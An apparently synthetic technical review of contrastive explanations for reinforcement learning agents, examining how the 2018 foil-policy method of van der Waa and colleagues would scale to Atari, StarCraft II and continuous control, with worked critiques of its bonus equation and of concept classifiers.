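# Scaling contrastive explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and the computational cost of a foil policy

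## Contrastive questions and reinforcement learning agents

A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A contrastive explanation of such an agent compares what it does with something else it could have done. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) proposed producing these explanations by simulation. The method simulates the agent's behaviour and the questioner's alternative from the same starting point, then reports how the outcomes differ. The paper illustrated the idea on a small grid, and left to future work whether it would scale to realistic problems and how much computation it would need.

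### An agent in a grid

Their grid illustrates the basic terms. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal in the top right, with traps, a forest and a monster in the way. The *state* is the information that describes the agent's situation at a given moment, which here means its coordinates and whether a forest, trap or monster occupies a neighbouring tile. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a single number. Every move carries a small penalty, and entering the forest a slightly larger one. Ending up in a trap or beside the monster carries a large penalty, and reaching the goal brings a large positive reward. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In this grid, a move usually takes the agent in the direction it chose, but occasionally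 takes it elsewhere.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with which the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. Later reward usually counts for less, so each step of delay multiplies it by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *return* of a run with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … is the discounted total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *action value* (or Q-value) Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. These definitions are standard, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives them in much the same form.

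Suppose the move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 100, every other move earns −1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and every move goes where the agent intends. From a tile three moves away, stepping towards the goal is worth −1 − 0.9 + 81 = 79.1. Stepping away first turns three moves into five and lowers the value to about 62.2. An agent that picks the highest action value therefore steps towards the goal. If someone asks why, "79.1 against 62.2" is a true but nearly useless answer. It gives the size of the preference but leaves out the delay, the traps and the monster, which a person would want to hear about.

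### Fact and foil

The case for contrastive explanations comes from the social sciences. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed over 250 publications on explanation from those fields and concluded that people generally ask why an event happened instead of something else, usually something they had expected. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls the event that occurred the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*.

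The foil usually goes unstated. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, rather than opening the window, or rather than letting Michael open it. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Under Lipton's difference condition, as described in *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), the answer should cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil.

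Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber disagree that all why-questions are contrastive. They hold that some are about a plain fact, asked out of curiosity, and need the whole causal chain as an answer, with no foil. They are probably right about some questions, but the contrastive reading has a practical advantage for explanation systems because it lets them leave out everything that the fact and foil have in common. Lipton showed that without a specific foil, answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires citing every cause of P.

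Someone still has to work out which foil the questioner means. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people infer it. They divided 200 participants into four groups and gave them all the same 15 short everyday scenes. One group picked the foil they thought a questioner had in mind. The other three judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what did happen, and what could have happened instead. The choice of foil followed the "could have happened instead" judgments most closely (a correlation of .82, against .62 for closeness and .58 for prior expectation). Of four language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B did best, agreeing with the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes. These numbers may not carry over to an agent playing a video game, because the scenes were about everyday events such as opening windows.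 Still, the finding suggests that a foil should come from what the observer thinks was possible, which may differ from the agent's own ranking of its actions.

There is one more adjustment to make for agents. An agent trained on expected reward picks actions for what they lead to, so the useful difference between fact and foil often lies in the future. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, give the example of a vehicle that took road A. Suppose it had gone another way and the trip had taken longer: the time saved is then the reason for road A. Their own program applies this reasoning to nurse schedules, and looks for penalties in the schedule that the questioner's alternative would have produced. (The "policies" in their title are written rules, not policies in the sense used in reinforcement learning.)

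### What a foil can change

A questioner may want to vary the agent's next action, its whole course of behaviour, or the situation it is in, and each of these requires quite different methods.

Changing the next action is the easiest option. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, built a tool called COViz that forces the agent to take one alternative action and then lets the agent's own policy continue for a further stretch, seven steps in their user studies. It shows the result side by side with what happens when the agent takes the action it prefers. This requires no new training, since the existing policy drives both runs. The agent's action value already scores taking the other action and then carrying on as usual, and the simulation shows the behavior behind that score. By default, COViz uses the agent's second-best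 action as the foil. That is a sensible guess, but Besch and Gerstenberg's result suggests it could easily miss the alternative the viewer had in mind. A single forced action may also have little effect, because the agent's policy can go straight back to what it was doing.

Changing the course of behaviour is harder. The example question in the 2018 paper asks why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. No single action captures that alternative. It needs a *foil policy*, a second policy that behaves as the questioner suggests, so that its consequences can be compared with the agent's. The foil policy must choose an action in every state along the other route, including states the questioner never thought about, such as one where the monster has moved next to the path. A fixed script ("right, right, right, up, up") would take less computation,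 but it fails as soon as one move doesn't go as planned, whereas a policy continues from wherever the agent lands.

One cannot always break such a question down into questions about single actions. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that answers 10% of requests with the same song. Each play is unobjectionable on its own, so only the pattern needs explaining.

Sometimes the alternative policy already exists. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes how an agent departs from a policy the user already knows. Where the two choose the same action, the explanation refers the user to the familiar policy. This avoids building a foil, provided the user knows a suitable policy.

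The remaining option is to change the state. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) presents a generative model that alters an image from a video game as little as possible until the trained agent would act differently. The answer takes the form "it would have gone left if the enemy had been over there". The method runs no second policy, because it only tests what the agent's existing policy would do in an invented situation.

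Papers use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" inconsistently. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reserves "contrastive" for the difference between two outcomes and "counterfactual" for minimal changes to the input, and notes that people often conflate them. Amitai and colleagues call their forced action counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word for alternative actions or policies that would have achieved better outcomes. Checking whether the action, policy or state varies is safer than relying on the label. Only a foil that changes behaviour over many steps needs a foil policy in the full sense, and the 2018 method was designed for this kind of foil.

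### From the grid to larger environments

A ten-by-ten grid has 100 positions for the agent, and at most 10,000 combinations if a monster can also stand on any tile. A computer can list all of these, but the environments where researchers usually test agents have too many states to list.

Atari games are the classic case. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) lets an agent play Atari 2600 games through an emulator's screen and joystick. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the console has 128 bytes of memory. Those 1,024 bits can hold about 10³⁰⁸ different contents, though any game reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Plaat puts the state space of the strategy game StarCraft at 10¹⁶⁸⁵. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) released a research interface for the game's successor and estimated that it has about 10⁸ possible actions at each step.

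In continuous control, an agent moves a simulated robot by setting the force at each joint, so the number of possible actions is infinite. Even a crude version with six motors and ten settings per motor has a million actions. Driving simulators vary a good deal in size, and the highway environment that Amitai and colleagues used is small.

| Environment | What the agent receives | Actions per step | Length of a run | Return to an earlier state | Source |
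|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 gridworld | Coordinates and neighbouring hazards | 4 | Until the goal, a trap or the monster | Yes, a simulation can start anywhere | van der Waa and colleagues |
| Atari 2600 | 160 × 210 pixels | 18 | 18,000 frames in five minutes | Yes, with save and restore commands | *The Arcade Learning Environment* |
| Continuous control | Typically joint positions and speeds | Infinite; 10⁶ in the crude version above | Varies | Depends on the simulator | Worked example |
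| Highway driving | 25 numbers | 5 | At most 80 steps in training | Yes, by reloading the simulation | Amitai and colleagues |
| StarCraft II | Map layers, partly hidden | About 10⁸ | Minutes to an hour | In principle, by replaying with the same random seed | Vinyals and colleagues |

Size is only part of the difficulty, because a *translation function* must also map raw states and actions to concepts a person understands. In the grid, "next to a trap" is almost part of the state. An Atari screen has 33,600 pixels, and no single pixel represents an enemy, so the translation function has to recognize concepts like "enemy" in the image before any explanation can begin.

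When actions are continuous, a question like "Why didn't you turn right?" doesn't fully specify the foil, because it leaves open how far right. The agent's second-best action is also of little use as a foil, because it may be nearly identical to the best one, such as a force of 0.501 instead of 0.500.

The number of possible alternatives also depends on the *horizon*, the number of steps a simulation runs. Over seven steps, the grid allows 4⁷ = 16,384 action sequences, Atari allows about 612 million, and StarCraft II, at 10⁸ actions a step, allows about 10⁵⁶. No system can run every alternative and let the user browse them, so the foil has to come from the question or from a good guess. Short simulations can also miss the consequences of a choice. Vinyals and colleagues note that the effects of an early choice of which units to build may not appear until the armies meet, much later in the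 game. A seven-step comparison would show two nearly identical bases.

Randomness can make two runs of the *same* policy from the same state end differently, so a difference between single runs of two policies may be due only to luck. The Atari emulator is fully deterministic, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) discusses an algorithm called the Brute that exploited this. It proposed "sticky actions", which make the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of taking the one just chosen. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) set the probability of a repeat at 0.25. The chance that seven choices in a row all escape a repeat is then only about 13%, so a scripted foil of that length would usually be interrupted. StarCraft II has little randomness, mainly in weapon speed and the order of updates, and fixing a random seed removes or reduces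 it.

Finally, a fair comparison needs both runs to begin from the same state. Atari's save and restore commands make that simple. Recovering a StarCraft II position by replaying the game is slower. At 22.4 updates per second, reaching a position half an hour into the game takes about 40,000 updates. The game also hides much of the map from each player, so a simulator that restores the full state contains information the agent never had. An explanation drawn from it could cite an enemy army that played no part in the agent's choice. A physical robot or car cannot return to an earlier state, so the foil can run only in a simulator or a learned model.

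Van der Waa and colleagues said scaling mattered because simulating several policies at once in large state spaces takes a lot of computation. This raises the question of whether hand-built translation functions and simulated foils remain feasible when the state is a screen of pixels or a partly hidden map. It also raises the question of how much computation is needed to obtain the foil policy and run it alongside the agent's own.

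## The 2018 method, step by step

Van der Waa and colleagues start with an agent that has already learned a policy. They turn the user's question into a foil policy, simulate both policies, and translate the simulations into concepts to find those that appear in only one. If no one has specified the environment's rules, they suggest training a separate transition model to predict the next state.

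### From states and actions to concepts

Raw states and numerical rewards don't make for a readable explanation, so the method adds two translation functions.

The first function, k, maps a state to a description in terms of concepts (k: S → C). It can consist of binary classifiers, each of which tests one condition. In the grid, the conditions are whether the agent is next to a forest, a wall, a trap or the monster, and whether it is in the forest. The second function, t, takes a description and an action and gives the probabilities of outcomes (t: C × A → Pr(O)). The outcomes are reaching the goal, landing in a trap, ending up next to the monster and entering the forest. Each outcome has a positive or negative flag so that the explanation can present good and bad consequences differently.

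The classifiers come from *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). Its system lets a robot describe its own policy and answer questions from human co-workers. Hayes and Shah demonstrated it on controllers that used hand-written conditional logic, tabular reinforcement learning and deep reinforcement learning. According to Saulières, the system takes a question such as "When do you do action a?", finds the region of states it concerns, shortens the logical formula for that region as far as possible, and puts the result into words.

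Van der Waa and colleagues objected to this approach because its overview of concepts and actions becomes too large to follow in bigger problems and shows only what the agent does. For example, "I go up when I am next to a wall" links a situation to an action but gives no reason for going up. Their method keeps the classifiers and adds the consequences of the agent's actions.

The agent trains on the raw states and rewards without using k or t, so in principle a developer can add k and t to an agent trained with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The classifiers can learn while the agent explores, because exploration produces plenty of examples.

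Even in the grid, the choice of concepts takes some care. "Next to a trap" leaves out which side the trap is on. If an agent next to a trap moves up, it may fall in or walk away, and a function that sees only the concept can't tell which. The paper's example question relies on a concept called "RightWall", so a working version of k probably needs a separate concept for each direction. Four kinds of neighbour in four directions, plus "in the forest", would make 17 concepts instead of five. (The paper's formula for simulated paths passes the raw state to t, which would also solve the problem but doesn't match the definition of t.)

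### From the question to a foil policy

The agent already has learned action values, which the paper calls Q_t. The method adds a second set of values, Q_I, to represent the user's preference for the actions in the question:

Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

The foil policy chooses actions from Q_f the same way the agent chooses them from Q_t. For example, if the agent always takes the action with the highest value in Q_t, the foil policy always takes the action with the highest value in Q_f.

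For the example question about going right until the wall and then up, Q_I favours Right until k detects a wall on the right, and then favours Up. The translation function k therefore affects the foil policy as well as the wording of the answer. If k detects the wall one tile too early, the foil policy will also turn too early.

Van der Waa and colleagues give two reasons for adding values rather than forcing the agent to do exactly what the user described, which would be simpler. The foil policy can take some other action when that leads to more reward in the long run, and the simulation still reflects how the agent really chooses. The first reason also has a drawback, because someone who asks what would happen if the agent kept going right may get a simulation in which it doesn't.

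To construct Q_I, the method runs simulations with the transition model and gives the user's action a reward in each simulated state. This is equation 2 in the paper:

R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(sᵢ, s_t) · [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here s_t is the state in which the user asks the question, and sᵢ is a later simulated state. The user proposes action a_f, and the agent prefers action a_t. R is the ordinary reward for a single step. The paper writes λ for the agent's discount factor (γ in the previous section), and λ_f is a separate discount factor for Q_I. The margin ε is positive and sets how strongly the foil policy should prefer the user's action. Only the user's action earns this reward, which greatly reduces the time needed to construct Q_I.

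The weight w makes the bonus fade as the simulation moves away from the starting state:

w(sᵢ, s_t) = exp(−(d(sᵢ, s_t) / σ)²)

The weight depends on a distance d between states and a width σ. It is 1 at the start, 0.37 at distance σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ. The paper's rule is that the horizon n should be at least 3σ, because by then the bonus is almost zero, Q_f is nearly equal to Q_t, and the foil policy behaves like the agent again.

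The rule compares a number of steps with a distance, so it assumes that each step moves the agent about one unit further from where it started. Counting tiles gives a reasonable distance in a grid, but it is much less clear how to define the distance between two Atari screens.

### Equation 2 with numbers in it

Suppose that in the starting state Q_t(Up) = 8 and Q_t(Right) = 5, and that the user asks why the agent didn't go right. Both moves have an immediate reward of −1, the ordinary cost of a step. For the foil policy to go right, the bonus has to be larger than the gap of 3. Let ε be 0.1 and let the two discount factors be equal, so that their ratio is 1. The weight is also 1, because the simulation has only just begun. Equation 2 then gives

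[−1 − (−1)] × 1.1 = 0

Right stays at 5, Up stays at 8, and the foil policy goes up. If the same happens in the following states, the method compares the agent's policy with itself. Training Q_I over many steps doesn't help, because all the bonuses are zero.

The equation uses immediate rewards, whereas the agent's preference depends on action values, which also include future rewards. In most of the grid, every move earns the same immediate reward, so the bracketed term will usually be zero.

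The sign also looks wrong. Suppose that going right leads into the forest and gives a reward of −2 instead of −1. The bracket is then −1 and the "bonus" is −1.1, which lowers Right from 5 to 3.9. The user's action gets a positive bonus only where its immediate reward is higher than that of the agent's choice. Even then, the size of the bonus isn't tied to the gap it has to close.

The discount ratio λ_f/λ also causes a problem. Setting λ_f to 0 makes the ratio 0, which removes the bonus altogether, but the paper says this setting forces the agent to perform the user's action as long as it hasn't moved too far from the start.

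All of this is a reading of the equation as printed, and van der Waa and colleagues discuss none of these cases. The likeliest explanation is an error in the formula rather than in the idea. Their text describes the bonus as compensation for the value of the action the agent originally learned, and that calls for action values. A version that fits this aim uses the gap in action values and drops the ratio:

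R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = w(sᵢ, s_t) · [Q_t(sᵢ, a_t) − Q_t(sᵢ, a_f)] · (1 + ε)

In the example, the bonus is now 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, which raises the value of Right to 8.3, above Up's 8. Dropping the ratio also explains the remark about λ_f = 0. With that setting, Q_I excludes later bonuses and equals the bonus for the current step, so the foil policy takes the user's action wherever that bonus is large enough.

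### How long the foil policy lasts

The repaired equation has its own difficulty, which comes from the fading weight. Keep λ_f at 0, so that each step has only its own bonus. The foil policy goes right as long as the weighted bonus exceeds the gap:

w · (1 + ε) · gap > gap

The gap cancels, which leaves w > 1/(1 + ε). Putting in the formula for w gives

d < σ√ln(1 + ε)

For σ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the distance limit is 0.62. One step on a grid puts the agent at distance 1, so the foil policy chooses right once and then returns to the action the agent originally preferred. The following table assumes action values of 8 and 5 on every tile.

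| Distance from start | Weight w | Bonus for Right | Q_f(Right) | Foil policy's choice | ε needed to go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.30 | 8.30 | Right | Above 0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 2.57 | 7.57 | Up | Above 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 6.21 | Up | Above 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 5.35 | Up | Above 8.5 |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 5.00 | Up | Above 8,100 |

Under the 3σ rule, the simulation should last at least six steps, but only the first follows the user's question. The outcome is much like that of the single forced action in COViz, except that the 2018 method requires far more computation. If a trap is four tiles to the right, the foil policy never gets near it, so the explanation can't mention it.

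The bonus fades gradually, but an agent that always picks the highest-valued action switches from Right to Up all at once, as soon as Right's value drops below Up's. The 2018 paper instead describes the foil policy as drifting gradually back towards the learned one.

One could choose larger parameters. Raising ε works for a tile or two before the required values climb steeply. Raising σ is more practical. On a ten-by-ten grid, an agent that starts at the left edge makes its last move to the right eight tiles from that edge. With ε = 0.1, the foil policy continues that far only if σ is at least 26. The 3σ rule then requires 78 simulated steps, although the whole route to the goal takes 18. The paper gives no values for σ, ε or λ_f, so it is hard to tell whether this problem arose.

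Setting λ_f above 0 makes later bonuses count too. How much this helps depends on Q_I, which, according to the paper, values only the actions in the user's question. With that Q_I and λ_f = 0.9, the value of going right at distance 1 rises from 2.57 to 3.99, enough to beat the gap of 3. At distance 2 the total is only 1.58, so the foil policy lasts two steps instead of one.

However, the paper also states that a λ_f close to 1 lets the foil policy take other actions when they create more chances to perform the user's action. This requires Q_I to give those other actions some value too. Going up first and then right therefore also earns bonuses, which removes most of the extra advantage of going right immediately.

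The bonus could also reward moving back and forth. From the starting tile, alternating between Right and Left earns 3.3 on every second step, for a discounted total of about 17.4, compared with about 6.9 for walking steadily right. Whether the foil policy would do this also depends on the agent's own action values, which penalize wasted time.

### From two simulations to an explanation

Once the method has a foil policy, it simulates both that policy and the agent's policy for n steps from the state in which the user asked the question. If the transition model is probabilistic, the paper's main suggestion is to take the most likely transition at every step, which yields one path per policy. The paper also mentions the alternative of building a Markov chain (a model of all the possible next states and their probabilities).

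A single path takes little computation and is easy to describe, but it can leave out the risks that shaped the agent's behaviour. If one move in ten goes astray, a six-step path goes as planned only 53% of the time. An agent may well avoid a corridor lined with traps because a move could go astray, but nothing goes wrong on the most likely path through it. The explanation can still include some of this risk through t, which gives probabilities for the outcomes. The paper doesn't specify how likely an outcome must be to be included.

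The method next runs every state and action on both paths through k and t. This turns each path into a series of descriptions and outcomes, written Path(s_t, π), where π is the policy. A template then turns the path into sentences. The template begins "For the next n actions I will mostly perform a", where a is the most common action, then lists the situations the agent will come across and the good and bad outcomes. Another template lists the situations separately for each action.

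For a contrastive explanation, the method compares the path under the agent's policy, π_t, with the path under the foil policy, π_f. The basic version takes the relative complement, Path(s_t, π_t) \ Path(s_t, π_f), which contains whatever happens under the agent's policy but not under the foil policy. A longer version uses the symmetric difference, which contains everything that happens under only one of the two policies.

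The choice between them matters more than the paper suggests. Imagine that the agent's route passes a forest and reaches the goal, while the foil route passes a trap and also reaches the goal:

- Only on the agent's route: next to the forest.
- Only on the foil route: next to a trap.
- On both routes, and therefore left out: at the goal.

The basic version would explain the agent's choice by the fact that it will pass a forest. The trap is the more likely reason, but it appears only on the foil route, so the explanation needs the symmetric difference to include it. Agents often act to avoid something, and explanations of those choices should mention the consequences of the alternative.

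The example compares individual concepts, but the paper's formula compares whole pairs, each with a complete description and an outcome. Read literally, the formula would count an entire pair as unique even if only one concept differed.

Sets also discard order and quantity. In the previous section's example of a detour on the way to the goal, both routes might pass through the same kinds of situation. The difference between the sets would then be empty, even though the delay was the agent's only reason for its choice. This loss of timing becomes more serious over longer horizons.

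### The pilot study

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations of the agent's behaviour in the grid. The explanations covered either the next action or the whole policy, and were either contrastive or listed all the consequences. The researchers also varied whether the agent's learned behaviour served as the fact or the foil. Participants saw the explanations in pairs and chose the one that better helped them understand the agent. Afterwards they indicated which properties had guided their choices, such as length, amount of information, and whether the consequences were short-term or distant.

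They tended to prefer explanations that addressed the policy and gave ample information. According to the paper, the preference for policy explanations may be due to the simple grid, where the best next action was usually obvious and explanations of single actions may have seemed trivial.

The preference for ample information is in mild tension with one purpose of the contrast, which was to limit how much the user has to read. But a contrastive explanation can still be detailed, so the two don't directly contradict each other.

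The study tested the format of the explanations more than the method for producing them. The contrastive examples used the agent's second-best action or policy as the foil, so participants never asked their own questions. The study therefore didn't involve turning a question into Q_I or checking whether the resulting foil policy did what the questioner meant. Participants reported what they found helpful, but the study didn't measure whether they could predict the agent's next move or spot a mistake in its policy.

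The paper also reports no running times, no results on any standard benchmark, and no accuracy figures for the classifiers or the transition model. Its authors left tests on "complex RL benchmarks" to future work, along with the question of "computational costs". They also planned to look for other ways to construct the translation functions, and to run a larger study of how much people learn from the explanations and how the explanations affect trust.

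### Later work

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on a complex benchmark. Several later projects use parts of it or pursue a similar idea.

Similar work is rare. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and found only six that compare an agent's sequence of actions with a counterfactual one, including the 2018 paper. Rachum and colleagues pooled the counts from three surveys and found 11 papers that explain trajectories, compared with 105 that explain single actions and 192 that explain policies. One of those surveys was an earlier version of Saulières's, so the two sets of counts aren't independent.

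Alabdulkarim and Riedl's (2022) method is the closest to the 2018 method among the other five works on Saulières's list. It also begins with the user's question. It carries out the action or sequence that the user proposes and then follows the agent's policy, so it doesn't need Q_I. It compares the two runs by their reward, the cost of their actions and the influence of each type of reward, which it estimates with models trained alongside the agent. Saulières illustrates it with another small two-dimensional world.

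The rest have different aims. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) use an evolutionary algorithm to find sequences that would have prevented a failure. Tsirtsis, De and colleagues (2021) look for a better outcome while changing at most k of the agent's actions, and solve this efficiently when the states are discrete. A follow-up by Tsirtsis and Rodriguez (2023) deals with continuous states, for which the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known. Stefik and colleagues (2021) compare the risks of different action sequences for a parcel-delivery drone.

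*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) states that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning only to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. That claim is a bit too strong if it covers counterfactual behaviour as well as counterfactual states. *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL* (2023) generates second policies for LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and for a simulated two-legged walker. It starts from a target return instead of a question about behaviour. For example, given a lander that scores 50 on average, it produces policies that aim for 100, 150, 0 or −50, and compares how they land. A user can learn how a better or worse policy would behave, but can't ask about a particular alternative.

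*Know your Trajectory* (2025) compares an agent's path with counterfactual paths in LunarLander and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum. It selects an important path, then checks whether deviating from it leads to a worse result. In Acrobot, every deviation from the path its new importance measure chose took longer than the path itself. An older measure chose a path that the agent could have shortened, so that path is a poor example of why the agent's behaviour is good.

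*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2018 method, though only a partial one. It borrows the 2018 paper's forward simulation to show when an agent's expected rewards arrive. Kim, Chen and colleagues chose simulation because it works without retraining the agent, though they note that real applications may lack a simulator. Users can also describe an alternative policy in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into code, which then controls the simulated system in place of the agent.

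The test problem has four connected water tanks and two pumps, and the agent has to keep the two lower tanks at set levels. In one example, the user asks why the agent doesn't use an on-off controller, which switches between only two settings. The foil policy takes over for 200 seconds of simulated time, or ten steps, and then the agent resumes control. Because the foil has a fixed start and end, it can't fade out after one step as in the worked example above.

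Kim and colleagues leave out Q_I, the classifiers and the set difference. Their system plots the water levels, pump voltages and rewards, and a language model explains the plots. This suits an engineer who already thinks in water levels, so the system hardly needs a translation function. The tank problem goes beyond the grid by having continuous actions, but its state has only six numbers, far fewer than the pixels on a screen.

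## Translating states into concepts people understand

The 2018 method needs someone to write two translation functions, k for concepts and t for outcomes, before it can explain anything. Both are easy to write for a small grid, but for an Atari game or a robot they could take more work than the rest of the method.

### From grid squares to joint angles

In the grid, k needs little more than simple lookups, and a program can check its rules against every possible state.

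An Atari game stores similar information in its memory, but without labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a temple full of ladders, ropes and enemies. A useful concept might be "there is a skull to the left". To detect this, a program has to find the player and the skull, either in memory or on the screen, and someone has to decide how close the skull must be to count.

A robot arm's state typically consists of joint angles and speeds. The gripper's position can be calculated from the joint angles, so checking whether "the gripper is above the table" takes one formula and a measurement of the table. But joint angles don't show whether a microwave door is open, so checking that requires a camera or another sensor.

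Some concepts also depend on more than one state, but k takes only one as input. For example, a single state can show that a walking robot is falling, while a limp appears only over several steps. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) suggests learning such concepts from sequences of states and actions.

People have to choose the concepts, write rules or label examples for them, and check the results. Even choosing the concepts can be messy. Sreedharan and colleagues asked graduate students to play two variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, and list the concepts that mattered. Six people named 25 different concepts for one variant, and seven people named 38 for the other. Some answers described strategies instead of states, and the researchers dropped four concepts whose meaning they couldn't work out.

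A developer who writes the list alone avoids this problem, but may not use the words that users think in. Sreedharan and colleagues raise this objection to the 2018 method. They also doubt that a developer can always mark the outcomes of individual actions as good or bad, as the method requires.

### How errors spread

Suppose a description consists of ten predicates (statements that are either true or false of a state), each correct 98% of the time, with independent errors. The whole description is then correct about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). The 2018 method describes every state on two paths, so six steps per path produce 120 predicates, and the chance that all are correct is only about 9%.

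Not all of these errors reach the user. If the method compares individual concepts, a concept counts as part of a path as soon as k detects it once. Missed detections are therefore often harmless. If an agent walks along a wall, for example, k can miss the wall in some states and still detect it in others. False alarms are worse, because a single one adds the concept to the path. With ten concepts that never hold on either path, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the explanation will contain at least one difference that doesn't exist about 90% of the time.

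Real errors are correlated, which helps a little. If both paths pass a shadow that the classifier always mistakes for a trap, the same error occurs on both and cancels out in the comparison. A developer could also require a concept to hold for two steps in a row, at the risk of missing brief events.

The foil policy adds a further problem because it leads to states the agent wouldn't normally visit. Classifiers trained on the agent's usual behaviour will be unfamiliar with these states, so their measured accuracy may be too optimistic for the foil's path, the half of the comparison that the user asked about. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest training the classifiers during exploration, which should reduce this problem because an exploring agent visits more varied states.

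### Rules and object lists

The translation function that takes the least computation is a set of hand-written rules over variables the simulator already tracks. A driving simulator records the position and speed of every car, so checking for "too close to the car in front" needs only a subtraction and a threshold. The number of features varies a lot. A driving method called D'BEAST uses seven, while work on the strategy game Tug of War used sets of 17 and 131.

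For Atari, someone first has to recover the variables. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that lists the objects in a game with their type, position, size and colour. The tool can find objects on the screen by colour and expected location (46 games) or read them from the console's memory (44 games).

To decode the memory, the researchers let people and agents play while the screen-based version tracked the objects. They then looked for bytes that changed with each object's position, and altered individual bytes to see what happened on the screen. Some games took more interpretation. In Kangaroo, for instance, several memory values determine the player's position, and some encode height as a category.

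Reading the memory is about 50 times faster than analysing the screen. On seven games, the memory method's average F1 score was 94% (F1 combines the share of reported objects that are correct with the share of actual objects found). SPACE and SPOC, two methods that learn to discover objects from pixels, scored 31% and 77%. The memory method was scored against OCAtari's own screen-based version, so the 94% measures how well two hand-built extractors agree. Some of the disagreement arises because the memory version has the advantage of keeping track of blinking and hidden objects. This probably explains why SPOC scored slightly higher than the memory method on Ms. Pac-Man, where the ghosts blink.

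Turning an object list into concepts takes added rules, such as one that converts "skull at (40, 70)" into "skull to the left". The list also leaves out anything its designers treated as background, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. *Frog Soup* (2025), which used OCAtari to describe a Frogger-type game to language models, notes that the list lacked the boundary between river and road and the five home bases the frog has to reach. An explanation built on that list couldn't describe the frog as about to enter the river.

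Newer tools reduce the decoding work. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to provide object-level states directly. For games without such access, *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extracts objects with general-purpose segmentation models and a few annotated frames. Of the two models it compared, SAM2 does better on video segmentation benchmarks, but the agents learned more from Cutie's features, so segmentation accuracy isn't a reliable guide to how useful the output will be.

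### Classifiers trained on examples

Sreedharan and colleagues tested learned concepts on contrastive questions about whole plans. The user proposes an alternative plan, and the system explains why it fails or has a higher cost. In Montezuma's Revenge, one alternative was to walk left instead of jumping over a skull. The system explained that the agent can move left only when there is no skull on the left.

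To find this reason, the system lists the concepts that are absent when the action fails. It then samples nearby states where the action works and crosses off any concept that is also absent in one of them, since the action evidently doesn't need it. If no concepts remain, the vocabulary is too small, and the system can ask for more. The 2018 method has no such check and would leave out anything it had no concept for.

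The researchers chose ten concepts for each of two screens. They trained one classifier per concept on around 600 positive examples and twice as many negative ones, or roughly 36,000 examples across the 20 classifiers. The classifiers averaged 99.72% accuracy. For the first Sokoban variant, the researchers kept 18 concepts, with an average of about 216 positive examples each, and reached 99.46% accuracy. For the second, they kept 32 concepts, with an average of about 178 positive examples each, and reached 99.34%. At 99.34% accuracy per concept, and assuming independent errors, a full 32-concept description would be correct only about 81% of the time.

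Scripts produced all these labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, the scripts and the classifiers both used the game's memory, so the classifiers were relearning rules that someone had already written. The Sokoban test is more informative because its classifiers worked from images. Neither test shows how accurate the classifiers would be if people provided the labels.

When a concept is rare, even a highly accurate classifier can also raise many false alarms. The rarest concept in Montezuma's Revenge held in 0.05% of sampled states, or 50 out of 100,000. A classifier that was wrong 0.28% of the time would find nearly all 50 but also raise about 280 false alarms, so only 15% of its detections would be correct.

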